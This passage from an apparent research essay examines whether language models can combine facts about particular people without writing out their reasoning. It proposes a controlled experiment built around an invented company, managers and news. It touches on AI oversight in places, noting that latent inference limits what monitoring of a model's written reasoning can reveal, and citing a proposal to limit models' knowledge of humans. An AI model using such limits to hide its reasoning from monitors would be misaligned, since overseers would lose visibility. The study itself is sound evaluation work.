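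Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out. The list of suspicious words was useful because few ordinary documents mention two or more of them. But almost any novel, email or court report shows how people behave, and a filter strict enough to remove them would leave little human writing to learn from. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human-made text and video. Such a system might still learn something about its designers from the tasks they set.

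### When separate questions are good enough

Asking about each fact separately is less misleading if the model can't combine the facts, as with the unexposed people in the experiment by Karmim and colleagues. A tester who asked only one-hop questions about those people would have missed almost nothing that the model could infer latently.

The same could be true of Priya. If one document states who her manager is, another states what the director told Martin, and no text uses Martin's news as a second step, a standard model may never connect the two facts without writing out its reasoning. Obscure private facts seem more likely than famous ones to go unconnected in this way, because fewer people write about them. A developer can therefore worry somewhat less about information that appears only once or twice in the training data.

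But this applies only to latent inference, so a tester who sees a model fail without chain of thought should run the same question with chain of thought. If the model then succeeds, the tester can conclude only that it didn't reach the conclusion in one pass, not that it is unable to reach it.

That narrower claim is still useful to anyone who monitors the model's written reasoning, but it holds only for the model tested. GPT-6 Astra's success with long chains is a reason not to rely on failures measured in older or smaller models.

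### Social knowledge

Theory of mind is the ability to understand what other people know, believe and want. A common test uses a short story about a false belief. For example, Martin puts a folder in a drawer and leaves, and Priya then moves it to a shelf. The tester asks where Martin will look for it. The right answer is the drawer, because Martin doesn't know that Priya moved the folder.

The prompt contains all the specific facts, so the model doesn't have to recall anything about Martin or Priya. It only needs a general understanding that people act on what they believe. A correct answer is relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal, since that understanding is a human model. But a correct answer doesn't show that the model can combine facts about particular people that it learned from separate documents. Models can also do better with knowledge from training than with the same information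 in a prompt, as GPT-3.5 did on hidden values, so a wrong answer doesn't rule out that ability.

Many experiments on stored facts use social relations, such as spouses, friends and enemies. They are valid tests of composition, but they don't test social understanding, because a model can find the birthplace of Russ's spouse by following two links without understanding marriage. Small transformers succeed and fail in much the same pattern when the relations are meaningless symbols.

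Social competence requires more than following links. A model predicting whether Priya knows about Leeds must combine her reporting line and the director's conversation with a judgement about whether Martin would tell her. Predicting what she will do next also requires knowing how people react to losing an office, and perhaps something about Priya in particular. Some of this knowledge is specific to the people involved, but a model could learn the rest from almost any novel, and would still have it if every document about the company were removed.

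The distinction also limits what a tester can conclude from a correct prediction. If a model predicts that Priya will look for another job, it may be relying on what most employees would do. The test is informative only if the facts about Priya make that common answer wrong. For example, separate documents might state that she already plans to retire, or that she asked months ago to transfer to another office.

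### Designing a test of combined knowledge

A tester could build such an experiment around an invented company with 100 managers, each with six staff. The director tells each manager one of 20 pieces of news, so that five managers hear each piece. Some documents describe who reports to whom and others describe what each manager heard, but no document mentions both the staff and the news. Each fact appears in many wordings, and the two kinds of document go into separate training sequences. After training, the tester checks that the model can state both facts, then asks what the director told each staff member's manager.

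For 50 of the managers, the training data could also include composed statements about three of their six staff, without naming the manager. These statements would use the news as a second step and leave the other 150 staff for the test. If the model fails even on those 150, the training or the prompt may be at fault, and the tester has learned little about what the model can combine. For the other 50 managers, the training data would include only the separate facts, so questions about their 300 staff would test facts that never appeared as a second step in training.

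Guessing among 20 equally common pieces of news would be right 5% of the time, or about 15 times in 300. If the questions were independent, chance would produce 25 or more correct answers in only about one test in a hundred. But six people share each manager, so the answers for those six may be right or wrong together, and the tester should allow for more variation. A shuffled baseline like the one in *Connecting the Dots* would be another useful check.

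A model that scores at chance may still be able to combine some facts. If it answers 15 of 300 questions correctly, and we again treat the questions as independent, its true accuracy could be as high as 8%. It would then be combining the facts in about 3% of cases and guessing in the rest. In a graph with 800,000 two-hop chains, that rate would give about 24,000 conclusions. A developer who needs to rule out rare successes needs a much larger test, or one aimed at the conclusions that would do the most harm.

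The tester should then repeat the questions, letting the model write out its reasoning, and with one of the two facts in the prompt. For another group of staff, the training data could leave out the reporting line but state what the person's manager knows. If the model answers correctly about the news but can't name the manager, that would confirm that it had stored the conclusion separately.

To include a social inference, the tester could give half of the managers an unstated habit of passing news on to their staff. The documents would report only small incidents, such as an employee cancelling an order the morning after her manager heard about a budget freeze. For the other managers, similar incidents would happen at random times. The tester would then describe a new piece of news and ask whether a particular employee is likely to know it already. If the two groups are the same size, always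 answering yes would be right half the time. Only a model that had connected the incidents to the right manager, and the manager to the right employee, should do reliably better.

None of this is possible with a finished commercial model unless its developer allows further training. Otherwise, an outsider would have to use real facts and a filter like the one for SOCRATES, but that filter can't cover private training data. The developer can search the actual training data.
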